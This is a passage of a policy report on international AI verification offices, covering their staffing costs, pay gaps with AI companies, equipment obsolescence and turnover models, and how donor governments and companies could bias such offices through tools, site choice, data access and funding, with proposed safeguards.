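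Checking a declaration would take some technical judgement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company claiming to have used USD 1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, which could be suspicious. It also proposes visits during construction to check that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

Inspectors could start with existing methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical tools that are not ready. An early AI agreement would therefore need many people before better tools could reduce the work.

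### Staff whom AI companies also want

Only about 1 per cent of workers have specialised AI skills, and even companies struggle to keep these workers, according to *Pay and Beyond* (2025). Governments offer much lower pay. The table's figures come from *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. METR, an independent organisation, also tests models, and the AI Office enforces parts of the EU's AI law.

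| Employer | Technical posts | Policy and legal posts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies, European offices | USD 241,000–422,000 for senior experts, over 724,000 in some roles | USD 199,000–290,000 |
| METR | USD 200,000–340,000 | |
| EU AI Office | | USD 52,000–109,000 |
| AISI | GBP 85,000–95,000 at level 4 | USD 49,000–101,000 |

The companies' figures exclude shares, which can add a great deal. Even without them, the lowest company salary for a policy or legal post is 1.8 times the highest at the AI Office. The technical figures are harder to compare, because AISI has grades above level 4 and the companies' range is for senior staff.

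AISI's salaries are this high only because they depart from ordinary civil service pay. At level 4, the base salary is GBP 42,495, and a "technical talent allowance" makes up slightly more than half of the total. A donor could fund a similar allowance abroad. After handover, however, the finance ministry would have to keep paying AI specialists twice as much as other officials of the same grade, and the allowance would be an obvious thing to cut.

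Even a well-funded institute may have high turnover by design. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the commentator tomsmilton describes AISI's technical staff as people from American AI companies who serve a "tour of duty" in government and can then help British start-ups. That may suit the UK, which has many such people and companies nearby. AISI can also offer unusual work, since by the same account it was the only government body outside the United States given access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. A small country's office could not offer that access or count on a steady supply of replacements.

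Pay gaps explain why staff might leave, but they do not show how many do. They also matter less for staff who keep a register, read building plans or escort inspectors, because that work requires knowledge of data centres and the law, not of how to train an advanced model. They matter most for the few specialists who can judge what a cluster of chips has been computing. Without these specialists, the office could still count the chips but would struggle to question an operator's account of their use.

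### Equipment that ages at different speeds

A radiation monitor has a long useful life because what it detects does not change; caesium-137 gives off the same kind of radiation every year. At Manila, for example, the United States expected to support its monitors for more than seven years before handover.

AI hardware changes much faster. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, introduced new generations of its data-centre chips in 2020, 2022 and 2024. At that pace, an office on a five-year grant would encounter two or three new generations, and its staff would have to learn how each one works before they could check it. The office could keep equipment such as cameras, seals and power meters, which do not depend on the model of chip.

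Equipment that reads signals from inside a chip would become obsolete sooner than equipment outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten think measuring power and network traffic might work even for chips with no built-in security features, though they consider it an open question whether such methods would cover every case. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that records the data passing between a whole cluster and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. If it works in practice, an operator could change its chips without making the monitoring equipment useless.

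Tests of AI models would probably become outdated fastest, since companies release new models every few months and a test that was hard for one may be easy for the next. They also need a lot of computing time. *Regulating AI Agents* cites work by AISI showing that larger testing budgets reveal higher success rates in cyber tasks. An office with too little money for computing could therefore conclude that a model is less capable than it is. The AI Office is backed by a large organisation, but its strategy for obtaining computing power remains unclear. An office that only counted and inspected hardware would avoid most of this cost.

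Some of the best equipment also does not exist yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require new monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre where states could run checks without exposing secrets. A donor that equipped an office at the start of that effort would be buying tools for manual inspection, and the host might have to replace them at about the time it started paying for the office itself.

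### Work between inspections

Hosting foreign inspectors would take up little of the office's time. OPCW members have budgeted for 241 industry inspections in 2027, little more than one per member. Even if all of them took place in the 81 states that had activities to declare for 2020, each of those states would receive about three. Officials who escort inspectors for only a few weeks a year will lose practice, and a minister may well question whether they have enough to do the rest of the time.

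The office would last longer if it also did work its own government needed. Scher and Thiergart note that the same verification methods could apply to domestic regulation of companies. An office could license large data centres, check that a new building matches its permit, or tell the electricity company how much power a site will need. These tasks would use the same register and site visits as the treaty work. That overlap matters because general technical work is not always enough. The Algerian police laboratory did forensic work every day but still failed an OPCW test.

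Reports of AI incidents could provide more regular work. In the Paris Declaration, governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories recognised the value of strengthening the reporting of serious incidents. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also use whistleblower protection to find hidden data centres. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblower programmes could still work if companies split AI development over relatively small clusters. Officials who handle employees' complaints in their own country would be practising a skill that verification would need even then.

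Testing chatbots for other ministries would be a poorer match. It might be useful and popular, but it would not teach anyone to find undeclared chips, and it would draw the office towards the work with the highest salaries and computing costs. A country with no large data centres would have little relevant domestic work and might be better off with one or two officials in an existing ministry, as in CWC members with little chemical industry.

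### An eight-person office after a five-year grant

Suppose a donor pays for an office with four technical specialists, a lawyer, a registrar and two inspection officers. The specialists earn GBP 90,000, the middle of AISI's range for level 4. The others earn GBP 50,000, which is close to what The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, offered research associates in November 2026 (GBP 46,415 to 52,494). The donor also spends GBP 1 million at the start on equipment such as cameras, seals, measuring instruments and secure computers.

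The salaries in the table are based on British job advertisements. All the other costs are assumptions, including the cost of equipping an AI verification office, for which there is no established price. The estimates hold prices and pay constant.

| Annual cost to the host after handover | GBP |
|---|---|
| Four technical specialists | 360,000 |
| Four other staff | 200,000 |
| Pensions and payroll taxes, at 30% of salaries | 168,000 |
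| Computing time, software and calibration | 150,000 |
| Training, travel and premises | 100,000 |
| Replacement of equipment every four years | 250,000 |
| Total | 1,228,000 |

If the equipment lasted ten years, as a radiation monitor might, replacing it would cost GBP 100,000 a year and the total would fall to GBP 1,078,000. Faster obsolescence adds about 14 per cent to the total cost, but salaries and related costs make up almost 60 per cent of it. The total is several times what the EU's CBRN centres had for each partner country in 2017.

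The average also doesn't show that equipment with a four-year life needs replacing at the start of year five, when the donor has one year left and little reason to spend another GBP 1 million. If the donor leaves this purchase to the host, the host's first annual bill will be about GBP 2 million (GBP 978,000 in running costs plus GBP 1 million for equipment).

A finance ministry could end the specialists' allowance and pay them only AISI's base salary of GBP 42,495. This would save about GBP 247,000 a year, including related costs, or one-fifth of the annual bill. It would also cut each specialist's pay by more than half, so some would probably leave.

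The office may have lost many of its original staff by then. The next table applies the earlier staff turnover model to this office, at annual rates of 10 and 25 per cent. The first three rows assume that the office trains no replacements.

| | 10% leave each year | 25% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Original staff left after five years | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Original technical specialists left | 2.4 | 0.9 |
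| Chance that all four specialists have gone | 3% | 34% |
| New staff needed each year to keep eight | 0.8 | 2 |

At the lower rate, the office would be short-staffed but could probably still do most of its work. At the higher rate, it would have about two of its original eight people left, and a one-in-three chance of having no trained specialist. It could avoid this by recruiting two people a year, or ten over the whole grant, but only if it could find and train them. The rate for an AI office is unknown, and for the specialists it could be higher than 25 per cent because companies pay so much more.

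In a poorer country, the lawyer and the registrar would probably earn much less than in London. The specialists might not, because they could move abroad or work remotely for a foreign company. The government would then face much the same competition for the staff who are hardest to replace, but with a smaller budget.

### Reasons it might last better

Many countries have few very large data centres, which could keep the office's workload small. Chip supply is also highly concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An agreement could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. If tracking worked, a state would have to search for hidden chips only once, when it joined. A temporary grant could pay for that search without leaving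 the host a large recurring cost.

The supply is concentrated, but nobody has shown that the number of sites would stay small. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 78 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but located facilities holding only 15 per cent of them. It was looking only for large sites, and a national office with legal powers could find more.

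The workload would grow if developers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer chips. If an agreement covered sites with at least 10,000 chips and had to halve this threshold every year to keep up, after five years it would cover sites with as few as about 310 chips. An office that began with five data centres to watch could have dozens by the end of its grant, including ordinary buildings that are hard to tell from their neighbours. Harack and colleagues plan for this by assuming that developers can train large models across many small data centres.

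Data-centre operators could also fund the office through fees. If five operators split the annual bill equally, each would pay about GBP 246,000. The chips alone at a site with 10,000 of them would cost USD 250 million, assuming USD 25,000 each, and the fee would be just over 0.1 per cent of that. Such fees are well tested in American nuclear regulation, but using them for AI verification is still conjecture. Governments competing for data centres may waive the fee, and an office funded by only five operators would lose a fifth of its income if one site moved abroad.

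Remote checks would reduce the need for inspectors, but they are the least proven of these advantages. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* yields raw evidence of how a cluster is used, which somebody must still interpret to determine whether the operator complied. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, one framework for auditing AI reserves its highest level of assurance for a combination of short-notice inspections, tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. The framework's developers say this level is not yet feasible. A donor planning an office should therefore not assume that remote checks will soon halve the staff it needs.

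AI tools have worked better as assistants. Krawec describes a system at the IAEA that collects news, scientific articles and other public material twice a day, labels it and uses AI to predict how relevant each item is to nuclear inspectors. Analysts correct the labels, which takes each of them five minutes to an hour a day. Krawec considers a similar database on AI highly feasible, partly because researchers could build it without the consent of any state or company. A small office could use such a database from the start, and today's models could also compare declarations with permits, invoices and electricity records.

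No one yet knows whether such tools could replace scarce experts in verification or only save them time. A capable model might make losing a specialist much less serious, because the successor could ask it to explain the files and check calculations. But an official with legal authority would still have to enter the building and sign the report. The office might also depend on a model from a company whose data centres it inspects. If that company were accused of cheating, it would be supplying part of the evidence.

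Sharing staff across a region has the strongest precedent. Most OPCW members have no designated laboratory and rely on those in other countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits. If four countries shared the eight-person office, each would pay GBP 307,000 a year, and if one left, the other three would each pay GBP 409,000.

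A shared team would still need each government to keep at least one or two officials of its own with the legal power to demand records and access to sites. Some governments may also refuse to let a neighbour's staff into data centres that handle military or commercial secrets. The OPCW's laboratories avoid this problem because samples are sent to them, whereas an AI inspector may have to go to the chips. A regional team could more easily start with work that does not require entry, such as training, maintaining instruments and checking public records, while each country kept control of its own site visits.

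## How donors could steer AI verification

A donor to an AI verification office could gain a great deal from a missed violation, whereas Germany has little to gain if the chemists it trains from African customs laboratories later miss a shipment. The most likely donors are the governments and companies with the most money and expertise in AI, and an agreement would apply mainly to their own models, chips and data centres. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in November that two countries and a limited number of companies hold most of the capacity to weaponise AI.

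The OPCW already faces a version of this conflict of interest, since it inspects chemical plants in donor countries. But the OPCW sends its own inspectors, whereas a national AI office might spend much of its time at data centres that a donor owns or supplies. The office would also have few other assessments to rely on. The Next Web (2026) reports that a UN panel of 40 experts found that developers still run many safety assessments of their own systems. The panel warned that poorer nations might be unable to inspect or audit the AI they depend on. A donor-funded office that could not question its donor would leave those nations in much the same position.

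### Three grades of steering

Donor steering could affect verification to three different degrees:

- Choosing where to help: the donor decides which countries receive money, training and equipment.
- Shaping what can be detected: the donor's choice of tools, sites or training leaves an office unable to find certain violations.
- Influencing what is reported: the office finds a problem but delays, softens or omits it because of the donor.

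Donors can damage verification directly only by shaping what an office can detect or influencing what it reports, because other states act on those reports. If an office's detector has a blind spot, or the office keeps quiet about what it found, other governments receive a clean report and believe it. When donors neglect a country, other governments know that nobody has checked it and can trust its declarations less.

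To see the size of the problem, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a country is hiding a data centre. A sound office would find and report it 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. An office whose tools have a blind spot would find it only 20 per cent of the time. An office under pressure would find it as often as a sound one but withhold half its findings. Other governments assume that every office is sound. The table gives the chance that the country is hiding a data centre when the office has reported no violation.

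| | Chance that other governments assume | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| No office | 10% | 10% |
| Sound office | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Office whose tools have a blind spot | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Office that withholds half its findings | 2.2% | 6.3% |

With either kind of steering, the actual risk is about three or four times what other governments believe. The risk is still lower than with no office at all, so even a steered office provides some information. The damage comes from other governments' misplaced confidence, which they could correct if they knew about the blind spot.

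Donors' choice of which countries to help can also do direct damage if violators can move. Smugglers have taken a harder route to avoid a border crossing with radiation monitors, and an AI developer could rent computing power in a country whose office no donor supports. Suppose ten countries host large data centres and donors pay for sound offices in eight, each of which finds 80 per cent of the violations in its country. The offices would find 64 per cent of all violations if these were spread evenly across the ten countries, but none if every violator moved to the other two. An international inspectorate could cover such a gap because the gap would be visible, but only if the inspectorate had its own right of access. The distinction between the grades therefore no longer holds where nobody else can inspect, and this matters most if a donor neglects a country because its own companies operate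 there.

### Which countries and sites come first

The United States and China already compete for partners in AI. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. In August 2026, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that Washington was preparing to exclude countries that also signed up with Beijing. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported that the draft letter to 35 countries was still unsent and warned against "duplicative initiatives" without naming China or its World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan had joined both groups, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), and China replied that forcing countries to choose would hinder global progress.

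Neither group pays for verification, but if a donor applied the same test of loyalty to verification assistance, an office could lose support because of its government's alliances. In a milder precedent, the Megaports Initiative equipped many lower-ranked ports because they belonged to another American programme. Researchers could look for such steering by ranking countries independently, for example by how many advanced chips they hold. They would have evidence of steering if membership of a donor's coalition predicted help better than the ranking did, or if help stopped soon after a country joined the rival coalition.

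A donor could also influence which sites an office visits. In Panama, the United States agreed that customs would at first scan only the containers that American officers selected. An American donor to an AI office might want it to look for smuggled chips in Chinese-run data centres, and a Chinese donor might want it to start with American cloud companies. Both could have good reasons, but neither would be likely to ask the office to inspect its own country's companies first.

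The office's record of visits could reveal such a bias. Suppose that companies from the donor's country own six of the ten large data centres in the host country, and that the office makes ten visits a year. If it picked a site at random for each visit, the chance of visiting those companies' sites at most once would be about 1 in 600. The office should have to explain such a record, though the explanation might be innocent, such as thorough inspections of those companies the year before.

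A donor's choice of which risks to fund can have the same effect as its choice of sites. If a donor pays only for counting chips, the office cannot judge what those chips are computing. This would benefit a developer that declares its data centre honestly but breaks the rules on its use. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres has called for states to agree on common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks. Agreed methods would give individual donors less room to decide what an office looks for.

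### Whose tools and whose experts

China insisted on its own monitors in the port programme, but in AI the donor would more often supply its own technology. A company that makes chips could provide the instruments for checking them, and a cloud company could store the office's register of data centres. The cloud company might then be able to see which of its own sites the office planned to visit, unless the office encrypted its files and kept the keys.

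Blind tests could show whether a tool has a weakness. An independent body would use hardware from several makers to set up test sites with undeclared chips or forbidden computing tasks, and ask offices to find them. If a tool found 80 per cent of the violations on a rival's hardware but only 30 per cent on its maker's own, the office would know not to rely on it alone. The test would not have to establish whether the maker intended the weakness, and some weaknesses are certainly accidental. UN experts have pointed out that AI models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so an office using a donor's English-language safety tests could miss failures that matter locally.

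AI models that anyone can download would make an office less dependent on a cloud supplier. The Next Web reports that Alibaba's Qwen models reached three billion downloads in six months. With models this widely used, an office might choose one just because its staff already know it. Alibaba could not switch off a copy running on the office's own computers, but the office would still have to test whether the model overlooked certain kinds of evidence.

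Donors could also steer verification less visibly, by supplying experts. At the IAEA, donors already pay for some of the people who evaluate safeguards data. An AI company could similarly lend engineers to a verification office. An engineer who expects to return to the company has a reason to treat it gently, and may sincerely regard its practices as normal. The office could check for bias by giving the same evidence to two teams, one with company staff and one without, and comparing their conclusions.

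Training raises a similar concern, although donors can train people well without steering them. German chemists helped the Algerian laboratory meet a standard that the OPCW had set and tested. AI verification has no such standard yet, so a donor that trained inspectors would also decide what counts as good inspection.

### Who receives the data and who can end support

An American laboratory analysed the scanning data from the ports. An AI office would hold more sensitive records, including chip locations, power readings and complaints from company employees. A donor with access to them could learn how much computing power its rivals have. If it also saw draft reports, it could ask for changes before anyone else knew what the office had found.

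Sharing data can also improve verification, because outsiders can check the office's conclusions. The danger is giving one donor exclusive or early access. An auditor could compare drafts with published reports to see whether findings about the donor's companies became shorter or disappeared after the donor read them.

Some recipients would probably resist sending such records abroad. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants governments to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource under national control (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Inspection records are a different kind of data, but a government that takes this view of training data is unlikely to be more willing to share the locations of its chips.

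A donor can also influence an office by threatening to withdraw support. If that support is access to an AI model, it could end much faster than funding does when a government pays its dues late, because a company or government can cut off access overnight. Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) criticise Washington for deciding on access to advanced models "on the fly". Beijing has also considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews. An office that relied on one of these models could lose it for reasons unrelated to verification.

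Donor influence is hardest to prove when officials drop a finding because they fear losing support, since the donor may never have asked them to. The timing of reports might provide a clue. If an office regularly reported fewer problems at a donor's companies in the months before a grant renewal than in the months after, auditors should look at the cases it had closed.

### What donors have offered so far

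The current offers are for general AI assistance, such as training, data sets and computing power. None of them funds verification, but they show what terms donors may want.

The most detailed proposal comes from the UN. Governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building (quoted in United Nations' *Objective 5.9*). United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) responded by proposing a Global Fund for AI with an initial USD 1 billion to USD 3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help the least prepared countries acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. In February 2026, Guterres called for the full USD 3 billion (UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). By late November the fund was still a proposal, and no government or company appears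 to have pledged money to it.

Even the lower sum, USD 1 billion, would be large compared with the cost of verification. Divided among the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable, it would provide about USD 11 million each, more than enough to equip the eight-person office described in the previous section and run it for five years.

Donors would sit on the fund's steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of the recipients. Independent panels would assess proposals, and the fund would publish contributions and decisions. These protections are useful, but the fund's financial reports would give only total spending. Unless the published decisions included amounts, outsiders would struggle to see whether a large donor's preferred countries received more money.

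The United Nations also suggested that technology companies donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise USD 1 billion a year, the companies would need USD 2 trillion in such transactions at the higher rate or USD 10 trillion at the lower one. Because these would be donations rather than a tax, a company could stop donating at any time.

Companies could also provide cheap services, such as computing credits, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". This may be a fair bargain for general assistance, since recipients get computing power and companies find customers. In verification, however, a company would be seeking business from a government that was inspecting it. Foundations would supply much of the fund's money alongside governments, and a foundation whose wealth was mainly shares in an AI company would have a similar conflict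 of interest.

The table lists the UN proposal and other prominent plans. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) reports the Chinese offer, which nobody had independently confirmed by August. The proposal for shared computing comes from a UN-backed summit in Barbados in November 2026, described in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

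| Plan | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | USD 1–3 billion sought | Voluntary; donors share control with UN bodies and recipients |
| Chinese government | 5,000 places in training and seminars over five years; a weather-warning system for 30 countries | None stated |
| African AI fund, announced in early 2025 | USD 60 billion sought | For African countries |
| Shared regional pools of AI chips | No amount stated | Governments, companies and foundations would contribute |

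The headline figures warrant caution because the UN found that donors had announced several AI funds without clearly identifying where the money would come from, and a training place can mean anything from a long course to a single seminar. A smaller start may be more informative. Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reported in October that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme would begin their joint initiative in five countries.

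One of the UN's suggestions was to pay some grants only when recipients reach agreed targets. This would need particular care in verification, because an office paid for each violation it found would have a reason to exaggerate, and one paid for good relations with companies would have a reason to stay quiet. Paying offices for passing blind tests would avoid both problems.

### How much say donors should have

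Donor influence can make verification more effective. If a few countries host most of the large data centres, dividing money equally among all countries would waste much of it. The EU's auditors made a similar point about CBRN funding. Donor governments also have to justify their spending to taxpayers, which was hard for Megaports.

Rivalry between donors might help too. The United States and China each have a strong reason to pay for tools that catch the other's violations. These arguments support letting donors set broad priorities and demand accounts of how an office spends their money, but not letting a donor remove its own sites from an inspection list or edit a finding.

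Recipients object mainly to having too little say. At the summit in Barbados, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said that small states often have no chance to share their views on rules that affect them. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Costa Rica called for safety claims that others can verify and for every country to have the capacity to help define the rules, according to a United Nations transcript. Civil society groups from developing countries went further and denounced the emerging AI order as lacking legitimacy (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*).

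These statements concern AI governance in general, and most recipients would probably rather have assistance with some conditions than none. The South Centre, for example, supports the proposed Global Fund. It also wants more partnerships among developing countries, which would give recipients a wider choice of partners. But the conflict of interest would remain if the partner were China, because Chinese companies' systems would be among those inspected.

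### Which safeguards would work

Having several donors helps most if they are rivals and each supplies its own tools. Suppose that an American tool finds 80 per cent of violations on Chinese hardware but only 30 per cent on American hardware, and that a Chinese tool has the opposite weakness. If the tools' errors were independent, an office that used both at every site would find 86 per cent of violations on either kind of hardware (1 − 0.2 × 0.7). Using both would cost more and would still miss any violation that both donors preferred to overlook, perhaps at a military data centre.

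Trainers could also come from a wider group of countries. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that fourteen countries, including Kenya, India, China and Brazil, have nominated institutions for a network on AI capacity-building. The network does not train inspectors, but a similar one could train them without relying on a single donor's methods.

Open tools would let outsiders look for hidden weaknesses, although publishing every detail could help violators avoid detection. A reasonable compromise would be to publish most of the code and let auditors from several countries examine the rest in confidence. The auditors would have to examine the hardware too, because open software can run on an instrument that gives false readings.

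Choosing sites independently of donors is a cheaper safeguard. An international body could draw sites by lottery, giving those with more computing power a higher chance of selection. Donors could suggest additional sites if they had evidence of a violation, but could not remove any. This would protect against a biased list while still using what donors know.

Adopting the IAEA's rule that donors may not pay inspectors' salaries would cost more. The host government, or an international organisation using assessed contributions, would have to pay the GBP 728,000 a year that the eight-person office spends on staff, while donors could still fund the rest. The rule should cover analysts as well as the officials who visit sites, because much of the judgement in AI verification comes after the visit, when someone has to interpret the records.

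Publishing donor agreements would make the other safeguards easier to check. Each agreement should state what the donor pays for, whose equipment the office must use, who may see its data and when the donor may withdraw. Auditors and rival donors could then compare these terms with the office's behaviour, although publication would not reveal a private telephone call.

States could weaken the threat of withdrawal by using a method from vaccine funding that the United Nations report describes. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges to raise the money immediately. If AI verification were funded this way, a donor that disliked an office's findings would still owe its share. But governments may hesitate to commit for so long to funding an office that might accuse their own companies.

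Some recipients would also have bargaining power. A company can choose between countries before it builds a data centre, but it cannot easily move one afterwards. A host state could therefore require random inspections, tools from several suppliers and published results as conditions of the building permit. Mottley similarly argued that when a government buys an AI model, the ability to shut it off should be a condition of sale.

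Countries without large data centres have much less to bargain with, and those competing for investment may be afraid to use what they have. They could strengthen their position by agreeing on the same permit conditions across a region. But a host that earns taxes and fees from a data centre may want to overlook a violation there, so international inspectors would need the right to visit without a request from either the host or the donor.
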